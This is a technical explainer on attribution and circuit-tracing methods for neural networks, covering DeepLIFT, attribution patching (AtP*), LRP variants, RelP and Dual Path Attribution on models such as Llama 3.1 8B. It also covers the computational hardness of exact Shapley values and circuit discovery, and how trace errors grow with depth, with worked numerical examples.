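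One way to keep the number of edges manageable is to score every neuron first and compute edges only among the top 1,000. That leaves at most about 500,000 edges per example, roughly a billionth of the full number for a 100-token prompt. This works well only if the scores are a good guide to which neurons have important edges. A neuron that raises the output by 5 through one later neuron and lowers it by 5 through another has a total score of 0, so the filter would drop it before its edges were computed.

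*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents another method, CircuitLasso, and derives how much computation it requires. The result contains the factor L(L − 1)d²/2, where L is the number of locations in the model and d is the width of each, so this factor is again the number of pairs. Whether CircuitLasso requires less computation than a method based on integrated gradients depends on how many locations the user includes.

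The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A network with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each has 14,336³², or about 10¹³³, paths that use one neuron in every layer. The residual stream also lets a signal skip layers, but including those paths raises the total by only about 0.2 per cent.

The chain rule adds up all these paths without listing them. The trick is the same as in ordinary arithmetic:

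(2 + 3) × (4 + 1) × (5 + 2) = 5 × 5 × 7 = 175

Multiplying out the brackets would give eight products, such as 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 and 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, which also add up to 175. Adding inside the brackets first gives the total without calculating the eight products. The backward pass does this at every layer by combining all the paths from a neuron to the output into a single multiplier. In a plain network with 32 fully connected layers of this width, it would find the sum of 10¹³³ products by using each of about 6 billion weights once.

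We can't tell from the total of 175 that one of the products was 40. A full trace, meaning an account of every route, would have to keep all such products separate, and no computer could store 10¹³³ of them.

Finding one strong path is much easier. A backward pass that takes the largest absolute product at each neuron, instead of the sum, finds the strongest path to the output with about the same amount of computation. But there are so many paths that even the strongest may account for a tiny share of the output, and large paths with opposite signs may cancel. It is more useful to know whether a few paths or edges account for most of the behaviour, which has to be tested on the network.

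### Attribution patching

Activation patching has the same scaling problem as ablation. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all the results from gradients instead. For a neuron that takes its activation from another prompt, AtP estimates the change in the output as

(activation on the other prompt − activation on the original prompt) × gradient

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the other, and the gradient is 0.4, AtP predicts that patching the neuron would raise the output by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Like gradient times input, this is a first-order approximation.

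Apart from its sign, the estimate is the gradient times the difference-from-reference, with the other prompt as the reference. Like DeepLIFT, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all neurons.

Kramár and colleagues rank the neurons by the size of their AtP estimates, then run activation patching only on those at the top. Finding the 100 most important neurons this way might take a few hundred passes instead of billions. Patching reveals which of these neurons AtP overrated, but a neuron that AtP wrongly ranked near the bottom is never tested. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses.

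Saturated attention is one source of error in AtP. The model computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, then applying a softmax. With only two tokens, the softmax becomes a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Suppose the first token scores 8 higher than the second on the original prompt, so its weight is σ(8) = 0.9997. With the key from the other prompt, it scores 2 lower than the second, which reduces its weight to σ(−2) = 0.12, a true change of −0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 8, with a slope of about 0.0003. AtP multiplies this slope by the change of −10 in the score difference, so it predicts a change of only −0.003.

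To fix this, Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them, which is similar to the Rescale rule. Doing this separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the text's length, but with a more efficient procedure the whole correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

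GradDrop corrects this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, computing new scores each time and averaging their absolute values. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the neuron gets a score of 10 and no longer looks unimportant. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve this. The added computation therefore grows with both the number of layers and the size of each pass. With both corrections, the method is called AtP*. It would take fewer than 40 passes on a model with 32 layers, whereas patching every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B over 100 positions would take 46 million.

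Kramár and colleagues tested AtP on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts such as one that asks for the country of Barcelona and one that asks for the country of Beijing. They measured how many passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. AtP needed far fewer than patching components in random order, in fixed blocks or in random groups. AtP* found some important neurons that AtP had missed. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because neurons whose effects cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. They recommend plain AtP for neurons in that case.

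Kramár and colleagues test AtP on models with up to 12 billion parameters, well short of the 70-billion-parameter model they use to show why patching takes too much computation. Checking which neurons AtP misses requires the patching it is meant to avoid, so the evidence is weakest for the largest models, where AtP is most useful. As a partial remedy, they patch random groups of the low-ranked neurons and use the results to estimate, with 99 per cent confidence for example, the largest effect a missed neuron could have. This relies on the effects of different neurons roughly adding up.

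Later work suggests that the errors vary from model to model and may be concentrated in a few places. *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses a task in which the model has to predict who received something, as in "Michael gave a drink to Jessica". It treats AtP as already accurate for GPT-2 on this task, but its theory predicts large errors for Pythia-410M. It corrects the estimate with a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes. The correction requires two backward passes for every attention head, or 2K in a version with K steps, so unlike in AtP, the number of passes grows with the number of components corrected.

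A researcher can use less compute by measuring exactly only the components where AtP's error is largest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80 per cent of AtP's error on GPT-2. The errors on one set of prompts also strongly predict the errors on another, so a researcher can find the problem components on a few prompts and patch only those. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and a larger model may have more such components.

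### Exact answers and worst-case hardness

AtP and DeepLIFT are fast because they approximate. Computer scientists have also studied how hard it is to compute exact answers. They usually ask whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that some method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. #P-hard problems, which involve counting solutions, are at least as hard.

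Computing exact Shapley values can be #P-hard. A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ groups of inputs to consider, or about 10³⁰ for a prompt of 100 tokens. Some models allow a shortcut that avoids checking every group. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the inputs are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. This is easy for a weighted sum, because its average output is its output on the average input. It is #P-hard for logistic regression, which is a single neuron that applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum.

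*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing Shapley values for neural networks is intractable even with one fixed reference, as in DeepLIFT, instead of an average over many possible inputs. With one reference, the computation takes polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) finds that SHAP stays hard to compute for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, even when the depth is constant. It becomes efficient to compute when both the width and the sparsity of the network are fixed.

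DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules run in polynomial time. If NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time, as is widely believed, then neither these rules nor any other local rules that run in polynomial time can give exact Shapley values for every network. Better rules could reduce RevealCancel's errors, but some errors would remain on some networks. Shapley values can still be approximated, for instance by averaging over randomly chosen orders, which gives estimates that improve with the number of samples.

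Circuits pose a similar problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate unit. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output after one removes all the other neurons. Simply trying every set is hopeless, since there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose just ten neurons from 458,752. Their main results include:

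| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for this input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that works for every possible input? | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Can one change the output by removing at most u neurons? | NP-complete |
| Can one produce a target output by patching at most u neurons? | NP-complete |
| Which neurons are active above a threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another? | Polynomial time |

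An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, one can test a given circuit by running it, even though finding the smallest one may be infeasible. The problems stay hard even when the network has few layers, and the optimization versions of the four hard questions are also hard to approximate in the standard ways.

Adolfi and colleagues show that a more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is achievable. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, though other neurons may be superfluous. The search puts the neurons in some order and removes them from the front. The output is correct with no neurons removed and, in any case of interest, wrong with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more neuron makes the output wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about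 19 runs for 458,752 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding algorithms, which run in polynomial time, tend to find quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why the circuits they find often contain unnecessary neurons and stop working on new inputs.

These results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, assuming the standard beliefs hold, but trained networks could have structure that makes the problems easier. Software routinely solves large instances of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that one could translate the single-input circuit questions into a form such software can handle. They doubt that trained networks generally have such helpful structure, because existing circuit-finding methods have given inconsistent results. That evidence is indirect, since a poor method could also give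 inconsistent results on an easy problem.

The hardness applies to stronger claims that someone might base on DeepLIFT's scores, such as that a circuit is the smallest possible or that no other set of neurons could produce the same output. It does not apply to DeepLIFT's own calculation, which always finishes after three passes. A researcher can test the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit and find that they reproduce the output, but still have no practical way to rule out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network.

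## Can DeepLIFT's approach be used on language models?

DeepLIFT's idea also applies to language models, but its original rules don't cover a transformer's normalisation steps or the products of activations in its attention layers and gated MLPs. Backward methods for transformers therefore need extra rules, and researchers have had to choose among several plausible ones.

### Dividing the credit for a product

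Let y = a × b. Suppose a is 2 on the reference and 5 on the actual input, while b is 1 on the reference and 3 on the actual input. The product rises from 2 to 15, so Δy = 13. Writing a⁰ and b⁰ for the reference values, the change has three parts:

Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb = 3 + 4 + 6

The 3 belongs to a and the 4 belongs to b. The remaining 6 exists only because both numbers changed, and summation-to-delta doesn't settle who should get it:

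| Rule | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a first, then b | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Change b first, then a | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Average of the two orders | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Gradient times difference | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The top three rows have the correct total. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values, which are easy to compute because the multiplier of a is the average of b's two values, and vice versa. Integrated gradients gives the same answer for a single product. The plain gradient counts the shared 6 twice.

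With a reference of zeros, the whole product of a and b comes from the two together. If a is 5 and b is 3, one can give all 15 to a, all 15 to b, or 7.5 to each, and the scores add up to 15 every time.

This matters for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The activation of an MLP neuron in this model is

SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the same normalised vector, and SiLU(g) = g × σ(g) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. One could treat SiLU(g) as a switch and give all the credit to u, or treat the two factors as partners and split it.

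### Attention and normalisation

In principle, DeepLIFT only needs a rule for products to work on a transformer, because every operation in a transformer breaks down into weighted sums, functions of one number and products. A softmax, for example, consists of exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The Rescale rule can handle the exponentials and the reciprocal, and the averaged rule can handle the product.

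The resulting contributions can be absurdly large, though. For example, a softmax over two tokens might have attention scores that are both 0 on the reference and both 5 on the actual input. The first token's weight is 0.5 on both runs, but its exponential rises from 1 to 148, while the reciprocal of the sum of the exponentials falls from 0.5 to 0.003. Working back through these steps gives the first token's score a contribution of 18.6 and the second's −18.6. These correctly add up to zero, but an attention weight can't exceed 1. The exact Shapley values are 0.49 and −0.49. Writing the same softmax as a sigmoid of the difference between the two scores changes the contributions to 1.25 and −1.25.

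Normalisation causes a different problem, because changing one input can change the outputs for the others. Llama's normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, which is 3.54 for (3, 4), so the result is (0.85, 1.13). If the 4 rises to 12, the first output falls to 0.34, although the first input is still 3.

Scaling the whole vector up or down leaves the result practically unchanged, so gradient times input always gives scores that cancel. For the first result above, the 3 gets 0.54 and the 4 gets −0.54, which add up to 0 instead of 0.85. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this "relevance collapse". In a model that normalises its vectors before every attention layer and MLP, this error can occur dozens of times in one backward pass.

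### Running DeepLIFT on a transformer anyway

Existing software can still produce DeepLIFT scores for a language model, usually with the Rescale rule. The RevealCancel rule is rarely available because it needs two numbers passed back to each activation, and frameworks such as PyTorch pass only one. It also needs separate totals of the positive and negative contributions to each neuron's input, which a normal forward pass doesn't compute.

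Neither rule covers products. If a library doesn't handle products specially, it uses the ordinary gradient, which counts the shared credit twice. That would explain why Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores no longer summed to the change in output in a network that multiplies activations.

Such scores may still rank the input tokens usefully. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used the Inseq toolkit to run DeepLIFT and seven other attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They randomly erased tokens, with probabilities that depended on the scores, and measured how much the models' predictions changed. Earlier tests of this kind were flawed because a method with larger average scores kept more of the text. Huang and Chan adjusted the probabilities so every method kept the same expected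 number of tokens.

When Huang and Chan erased the high-scoring tokens, DeepLIFT had the second-largest average effect on both models, behind a method they had designed themselves. The margins were small. On one model, DeepLIFT scored 0.887, gradient times input 0.878 and random scores 0.779. On the other, the figures were 0.517, 0.493 and 0.499.

The larger lead over random scores comes mostly from one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the two sets of film reviews, DeepLIFT did slightly worse than random scores on that model. When Huang and Chan instead kept the high-scoring tokens and erased the rest, no method was clearly best, and most beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. These results weakly support using DeepLIFT on language models, and they concern input tokens rather than neurons.

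Papers introducing large DNA models with attention have mostly used methods other than DeepLIFT. Enformer predicts gene activity from about 200,000 letters of DNA, and its paper used scores from gradient times input and from attention weights. The paper on its successor, Borzoi, used gradients and virtual mutations. AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters, and its paper relied on virtual mutations, which require no rule for attention.

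### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Much of the work on transformers builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. LRP starts with the value of the output, such as a logit of 5, and calls it relevance. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its sum:

relevance of i = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × relevance of j

Here xᵢwᵢⱼ is the amount neuron i adds to neuron j's sum, zⱼ. If zⱼ = 6 + 4 = 10 and neuron j has a relevance of 5, its two inputs get 3 and 2. A function of one number passes all its relevance to that number.

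Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, group LRP with DeepLIFT, Shapley values and gradient times input because they all divide an output into parts that should add up. In a network without biases whose functions all pass through the origin, the LRP rule above gives the same scores as DeepLIFT with Rescale and a reference of zeros. But LRP explains the output itself, while DeepLIFT explains how it differs from the output on a reference the user chooses.

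LRP is a collection of rules, and the scores depend on which rules are used. Sixt and colleagues found that some versions, which emphasise positive contributions, give scores that are nearly independent of the later layers. For language models, Achtibat and colleagues use the version above, which keeps the signs. They use a version that favours positive contributions only for image transformers, where they found the plain scores noisy.

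AttnLRP adds rules for attention. At a product, each factor gets half the relevance. The softmax is harder, because it gives every token a weight of 1/N even when all N scores are zero, so some of each weight isn't due to the scores at all. Achtibat and colleagues treat this part like a bias, which absorbs relevance:

relevance of score i = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣⱼRⱼ)

xᵢ is the score that enters the softmax, sᵢ is the resulting weight and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight. The formula avoids the huge cancelling numbers of the step-by-step approach, but it relies on the slope of the softmax at the actual input, so saturation comes back. Suppose two tokens have scores of 8 and 0, and the first token's weight of 0.9997 has a relevance of 1. The first score then gets only 8 × (1 − 0.9997), or about 0.003, and the bias absorbs the rest. A comparison with equal scores would instead credit the rise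 in the weight from 0.5 to 0.9997.

AttnLRP scores hidden neurons as well as inputs, with about as much computation as one backward pass. In one demonstration, a model completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues used the scores to find a neuron associated with cold, and switching it off removed that answer. Activating other neurons changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store". The example shows that the scores can be used to find neurons that control an answer, but not how many such neurons they miss.

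### Should relevance pass through the attention weights?

A simpler approach is to treat the attention weights as constants and pass all the relevance to the values, the vectors that the weights combine. This version is called CP-LRP. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared it with AttnLRP on BERT, an early transformer, using two sets of film reviews. They removed one token at a time, recorded the change in the output, and correlated these changes with each method's scores:

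| Method | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Ignoring the attention weights more than doubled the correlation on the short reviews and made almost no difference on the long ones. The improvement came mainly from the middle and later layers. When You and colleagues instead removed many tokens in order of importance, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the short reviews and slightly worse on the long ones.

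Removing one token at a time is an imperfect standard because it misses redundant evidence, as in the saturated network. A low correlation with its results therefore doesn't prove that a method is wrong, but it does show that the method's scores can't replace this test.

You et al. also object to splitting products equally. In 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the final product gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the pair, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Equal splitting therefore fails implementation invariance, as Rescale does. The exact Shapley values are 8 each, because removing any one factor takes the result to zero.

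To see whether this matters in a trained network, You et al. built two small attention networks without a softmax that computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. A real transformer's matrices can't be reordered this directly because there is a softmax between the two products, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

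### How RelP works

RelP, short for relevance patching, combines LRP's rules with the comparison between two prompts used in attribution patching. Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently and kept the name. For a model like Llama, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the actual prompt and on a reference prompt, and save the activations.
2. Start a backward pass from the target on the actual prompt.
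3. At each normalisation step, freeze the root mean square, so that the step just divides by a constant.
4. At each SiLU, freeze the factor σ(g), so that the function just multiplies g by a constant.
5. In each attention layer, freeze the attention weights.
6. At each remaining product of two activations, halve the gradient that goes to each factor.
7. Multiply the resulting gradient for each neuron by that neuron's difference between the two prompts.

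To freeze a number means to treat it as a constant in the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's predictions don't change. The score is

(activation on the actual prompt − activation on the reference) × modified gradient

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign. Like attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

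For example, if a neuron has g = 2 and u = 3, then σ(g) is 0.88, SiLU(g) is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, and the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. With a reference of zeros, the multiplier of u is half of SiLU(g), or 0.88, so u gets a score of 0.88 × 3 = 2.64. The multiplier of g is half of u times the frozen σ(g), or 1.32, so g also gets a score of 1.32 × 2 = 2.64, and the two scores add up to the activation.

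Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the task of predicting who receives an object. They used 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each part of a model, they compared the scores from RelP and attribution patching with the results of activation patching. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

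That case shows the largest gain. RelP also did clearly better on the residual stream, but the gains on attention outputs were smaller. The comparison used totals for whole layers at each token position, so it doesn't show how well RelP ranks single neurons. It also depended on prompts with a ready-made counterpart and a one-word answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

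### What RelP shares with DeepLIFT

Both methods combine local rules in one backward pass and multiply the result by a difference from a reference. When the reference is zero, the SiLU rule is identical to Rescale. SiLU(0) is 0, so Rescale's multiplier is SiLU(g)/g, which equals the frozen factor σ(g).

DeepLIFT uses the reference to compute every multiplier, while RelP computes its multipliers from the actual prompt alone and uses the reference only at the end. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP's scores still add up to the output when the reference is zeros, but they may not add up to the change in output when the reference is another prompt. For the product above, which rose from 2 to 15, halving the gradients gives a and b scores of 4.5 and 5, which add up to 9.5 rather than the actual change of 13.

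RelP can also reintroduce the saturation problem. Suppose the input to a SiLU is 5 on the reference and −5 on the actual prompt. The SiLU's output falls from 4.97 to −0.03, a change of −5. Rescale uses a multiplier of −5 / −10 = 0.5 and accounts for the full change. RelP uses the frozen value σ(−5) = 0.007 as its multiplier and accounts for only −0.07. DeepLIFT was designed for cases like this, where a neuron matters because the actual prompt switched it off, and RelP can give almost no credit to whatever switched it off.

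Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it also gives a score of zero to any neuron whose only role is to direct attention. Suppose an attention head reads from two tokens whose values are 10 and 0 on both the reference prompt and the actual prompt. On the reference prompt, the attention weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the head's output is 1. On the actual prompt, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 9. The values are the same on both prompts, so RelP assigns none of the increase of 8 to anything before this head.

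These are real gaps, but DeepLIFT's own rules would run into the softmax and normalisation problems described above. To test whether RelP's simplifications do much harm, one can keep only the neurons it selects.

### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, using subject-verb agreement as the task. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". Some prompts put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the correct verb is "have". Each prompt was paired with one whose subject differed in number (singular or plural). The target was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

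For each of four sentence types, they averaged the RelP scores over 300 pairs of prompts and kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit. They then used 40 new pairs to test it. They set every MLP neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

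"Circuit", "all ablated" and "full model" stand for the logit difference in each condition. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron ablated and 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.75. They also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should remove the model's preference.

With about 200 neurons, a tiny share of the model's total, the circuits were nearly perfect on both tests. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to be equally faithful, even though it used ten backward passes to RelP's one. RelP also did better than integrated gradients with a reference of zeros, which matters because most real prompts have no natural counterpart to serve as the reference. Arora and colleagues report similar results for the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

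Part of the success came from scoring an MLP's hidden units. Earlier studies had often scored the MLP's outputs, after it projects the hidden units back into the residual stream. With integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those made of outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which gives individual units a meaning that the mixed outputs lack.

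The 200 neurons are not the whole computation, because the attention layers kept running in every condition. The sentences also followed fixed templates, which makes it easier for one small set of neurons to work for all of them.

The connections were much less sparse. To score a connection, Arora and colleagues work out what share of the later neuron's activation comes from the earlier one, then multiply that share by the later neuron's score. If the earlier neuron accounts for 2 of an activation of 8, and the later neuron has a score of 4, the connection gets a score of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues used the same idea of passing on shares of credit to derive DeepLIFT's chain rule in 2016.

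Among the top 1,000 neurons, it took about 100,000 edges to get past 80 per cent faithfulness. The paper calls this 10 per cent of the candidates, but it also gives a total of up to 500,000 candidates per example, so the share would be at least 20 per cent. The 10 per cent figure would fit if the total counted each pair of neurons in both directions. Either way, a diagram with 100,000 edges is too big to read, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

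### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a model's output on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. They used the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, a reference of zeros, and the sum of the five highest logits as the target.

They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum, except for 12 that they excluded by hand, which left 257. They then picked out 23 of these and sorted them into six groups, using existing written descriptions of what each neuron responds to: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model in 2025.

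They checked the groups by steering them, which meant multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on a set of 50 such questions. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state by setting only that neuron's activation to between 0 and 2 times its normal value.

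This is good evidence that the chosen neurons can control the answer and that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence that the trace alone explains the answer. People chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and left out 234 other high-scoring neurons. A factor of −4 also pushes activations far from their normal values, so steering can have a larger effect than the neurons usually do.

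### Dual Path Attribution

RelP leaves out how a model computes its attention weights. Dual Path Attribution, which Jantsch and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, includes this computation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full under a newer name.

The method starts with the direction in the residual stream that raises the chosen token's logit, and passes this vector back through the layers. At each layer, it divides the credit between content paths and control paths. Content paths carry information through the attention values and the factor u in the MLP. Control paths determine how much of it gets through, using the attention queries and keys and the gate g. By default, content and control each get half the credit, and attention layers split the control half equally between queries and keys. The score of a neuron or an attention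 head is the dot product of its output and the vector at that point.

For the gated MLP, this is the same as RelP's half rule. In the attention layers, Jantsch and colleagues use the softmax rule from AttnLRP, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the scores' total and the logit was 0.73 at the input, which is smaller than the 1.01 for gradient times input but still large. The method needs no reference, so it explains a logit as a whole and can't focus on what differs between two prompts.

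Jantsch and colleagues tested DeepLIFT's approach on Llama 3.1 8B by keeping or removing the highest-scoring neurons and attention heads. On factual prompts, it had a combined score of 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching. When the model had to predict who receives an object, the approach scored 86.9 and attribution patching scored 84.4. Ranking the attention heads by the size of their activations scored higher than both, at 92.9. The researchers attribute the weaker result partly to tracing a single logit, which misses components that lower competing answers. The comparison left out RelP and AttnLRP, so it doesn't show which backward method is best.

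They also patched all 1,024 attention heads one by one on the second task. The correlation between the method's scores and the real effects was 0.80, and the two lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 70 per cent. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was close to random. The method is much better at finding the important heads than at ranking the rest. On a set of questions with long passages, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

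The best division of credit depended on what Jantsch and colleagues were scoring. Input tokens on the factual prompts were scored best when content got 50 to 70 per cent, and neurons and heads when control got about 80 per cent. They settled on equal shares as a compromise. The difference fits You and colleagues' finding that ignoring the attention weights can improve scores for input tokens, and it suggests that this shortcut may do more harm when the aim is to find internal components.

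## Do larger networks make traces less accurate or harder to read?

More computing power makes a trace faster, but it doesn't remove the approximations in the local rules or show what a high-scoring neuron detects. Both problems could get worse in larger networks. The few results that compare accuracy across network sizes are mixed. A larger network has more neurons, which could make a trace harder to read, but it isn't clear that more of them matter to any one output.

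### How small errors add up

DeepLIFT's scores have the correct total at every layer, so an error can only assign part of the score to the wrong neurons. Suppose 5 per cent of the correctly placed score goes to the wrong neurons at each layer, and none of it later returns to the right ones. About 90 per cent of the score is still in the right place after two layers, but only about 19 per cent (0.95³²) after 32 layers.

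Attribution patching doesn't ensure that its scores add up to the correct total, so they can also have the wrong size. If each layer made the gradient 5 per cent too large, it would be nearly five times its correct size after 32 layers. If each layer were equally likely to make it too large or too small, the errors would partly cancel, and the final error would typically be around 30 per cent.

Transformers probably do better than this, because the residual stream lets a signal skip most layers. A signal that passes through only three layers would keep about 86 per cent of its score in the right place. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model usually affected only a few later layers. They also cite earlier work on image networks with similar skip connections, in which most of the important paths were short.

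### Do gradients get noisier with depth?

A small construction shows how depth can spoil a gradient. Take the function

h(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, h rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. If ten copies are stacked, each feeding the next, the output still stays between 0 and 1, but it now has 1,024 straight pieces with slopes of 1,024 or −1,024. At x = 0.3, gradient times input gives a score of about 307 or −307 for an output that can't exceed 1, and moving x by a thousandth is enough to flip the sign. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives x a score exactly equal to the change in output, which is easy here because there are no other inputs to share the change with.

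*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports earlier work in which gradients fluctuated more sharply as networks got deeper, until the gradients resembled white noise. Trained networks don't necessarily behave this way.

Integrated gradients averages out such fluctuations if it samples enough points. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, tested this on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, by comparing the sum of the scores with the true change in output. For the large version of BERT on news articles, the sum came within 5 per cent of the true change in 100 steps or fewer for more than 60 of 100 texts, and within 1,000 steps for 98. A few texts never settled, with some errors above 700 per cent even at 5,000 steps, and adding steps sometimes made the error larger.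 The gradient was close to zero along most of the line and very large over short stretches, so the result depended on whether a sampling point fell within one of those stretches.

Arora and colleagues cite this study for the claim that integrated gradients is noisy on deep models. The study shows noise, but not that the noise grows with depth. Across three datasets, all 300 texts came within 5 per cent in 1,000 steps for the base version of BERT, and 296 did for the large version, which has twice as many layers. For RoBERTa, the counts were 294 for the base version and 296 for the large one.

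The RelP paper has a comparison within one family. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlated each method's scores for MLP outputs with the results of activation patching on three sizes of GPT-2:

| Model | Layers | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.006 | 0.956 |

Both methods did worst on the largest model, but attribution patching did much better on the medium model than on the small one. Three models and one task are too few to establish a trend.

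Plain gradients can also work well on a much larger model. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama 3.1 with a public benchmark that scores connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. Over five tasks, scoring connections at random averaged 0.74, the best version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10, and RelP and plain gradients both averaged 0.08. Scoring such large components may hide errors that would appear in single neurons.

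In preliminary trials for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, fast approximations such as attribution patching on edges didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers used activation patching instead and kept every MLP in the circuit to limit the computation.

No study seems to have set out to measure how a trace's error changes with model size within a single model family. Such a study would need several tasks and exact patching results for the largest models, where those results are hardest to obtain.

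### Self-repair

Researchers usually check a trace by ablating the parts with the highest scores. In language models, later parts often compensate for the ablation, an effect called self-repair. The output then changes less than the scores predict, even if the scores are accurate for the original run.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of each layer's effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The ablation effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and later layers can respond. In most cases, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it also deprives later layers of information.

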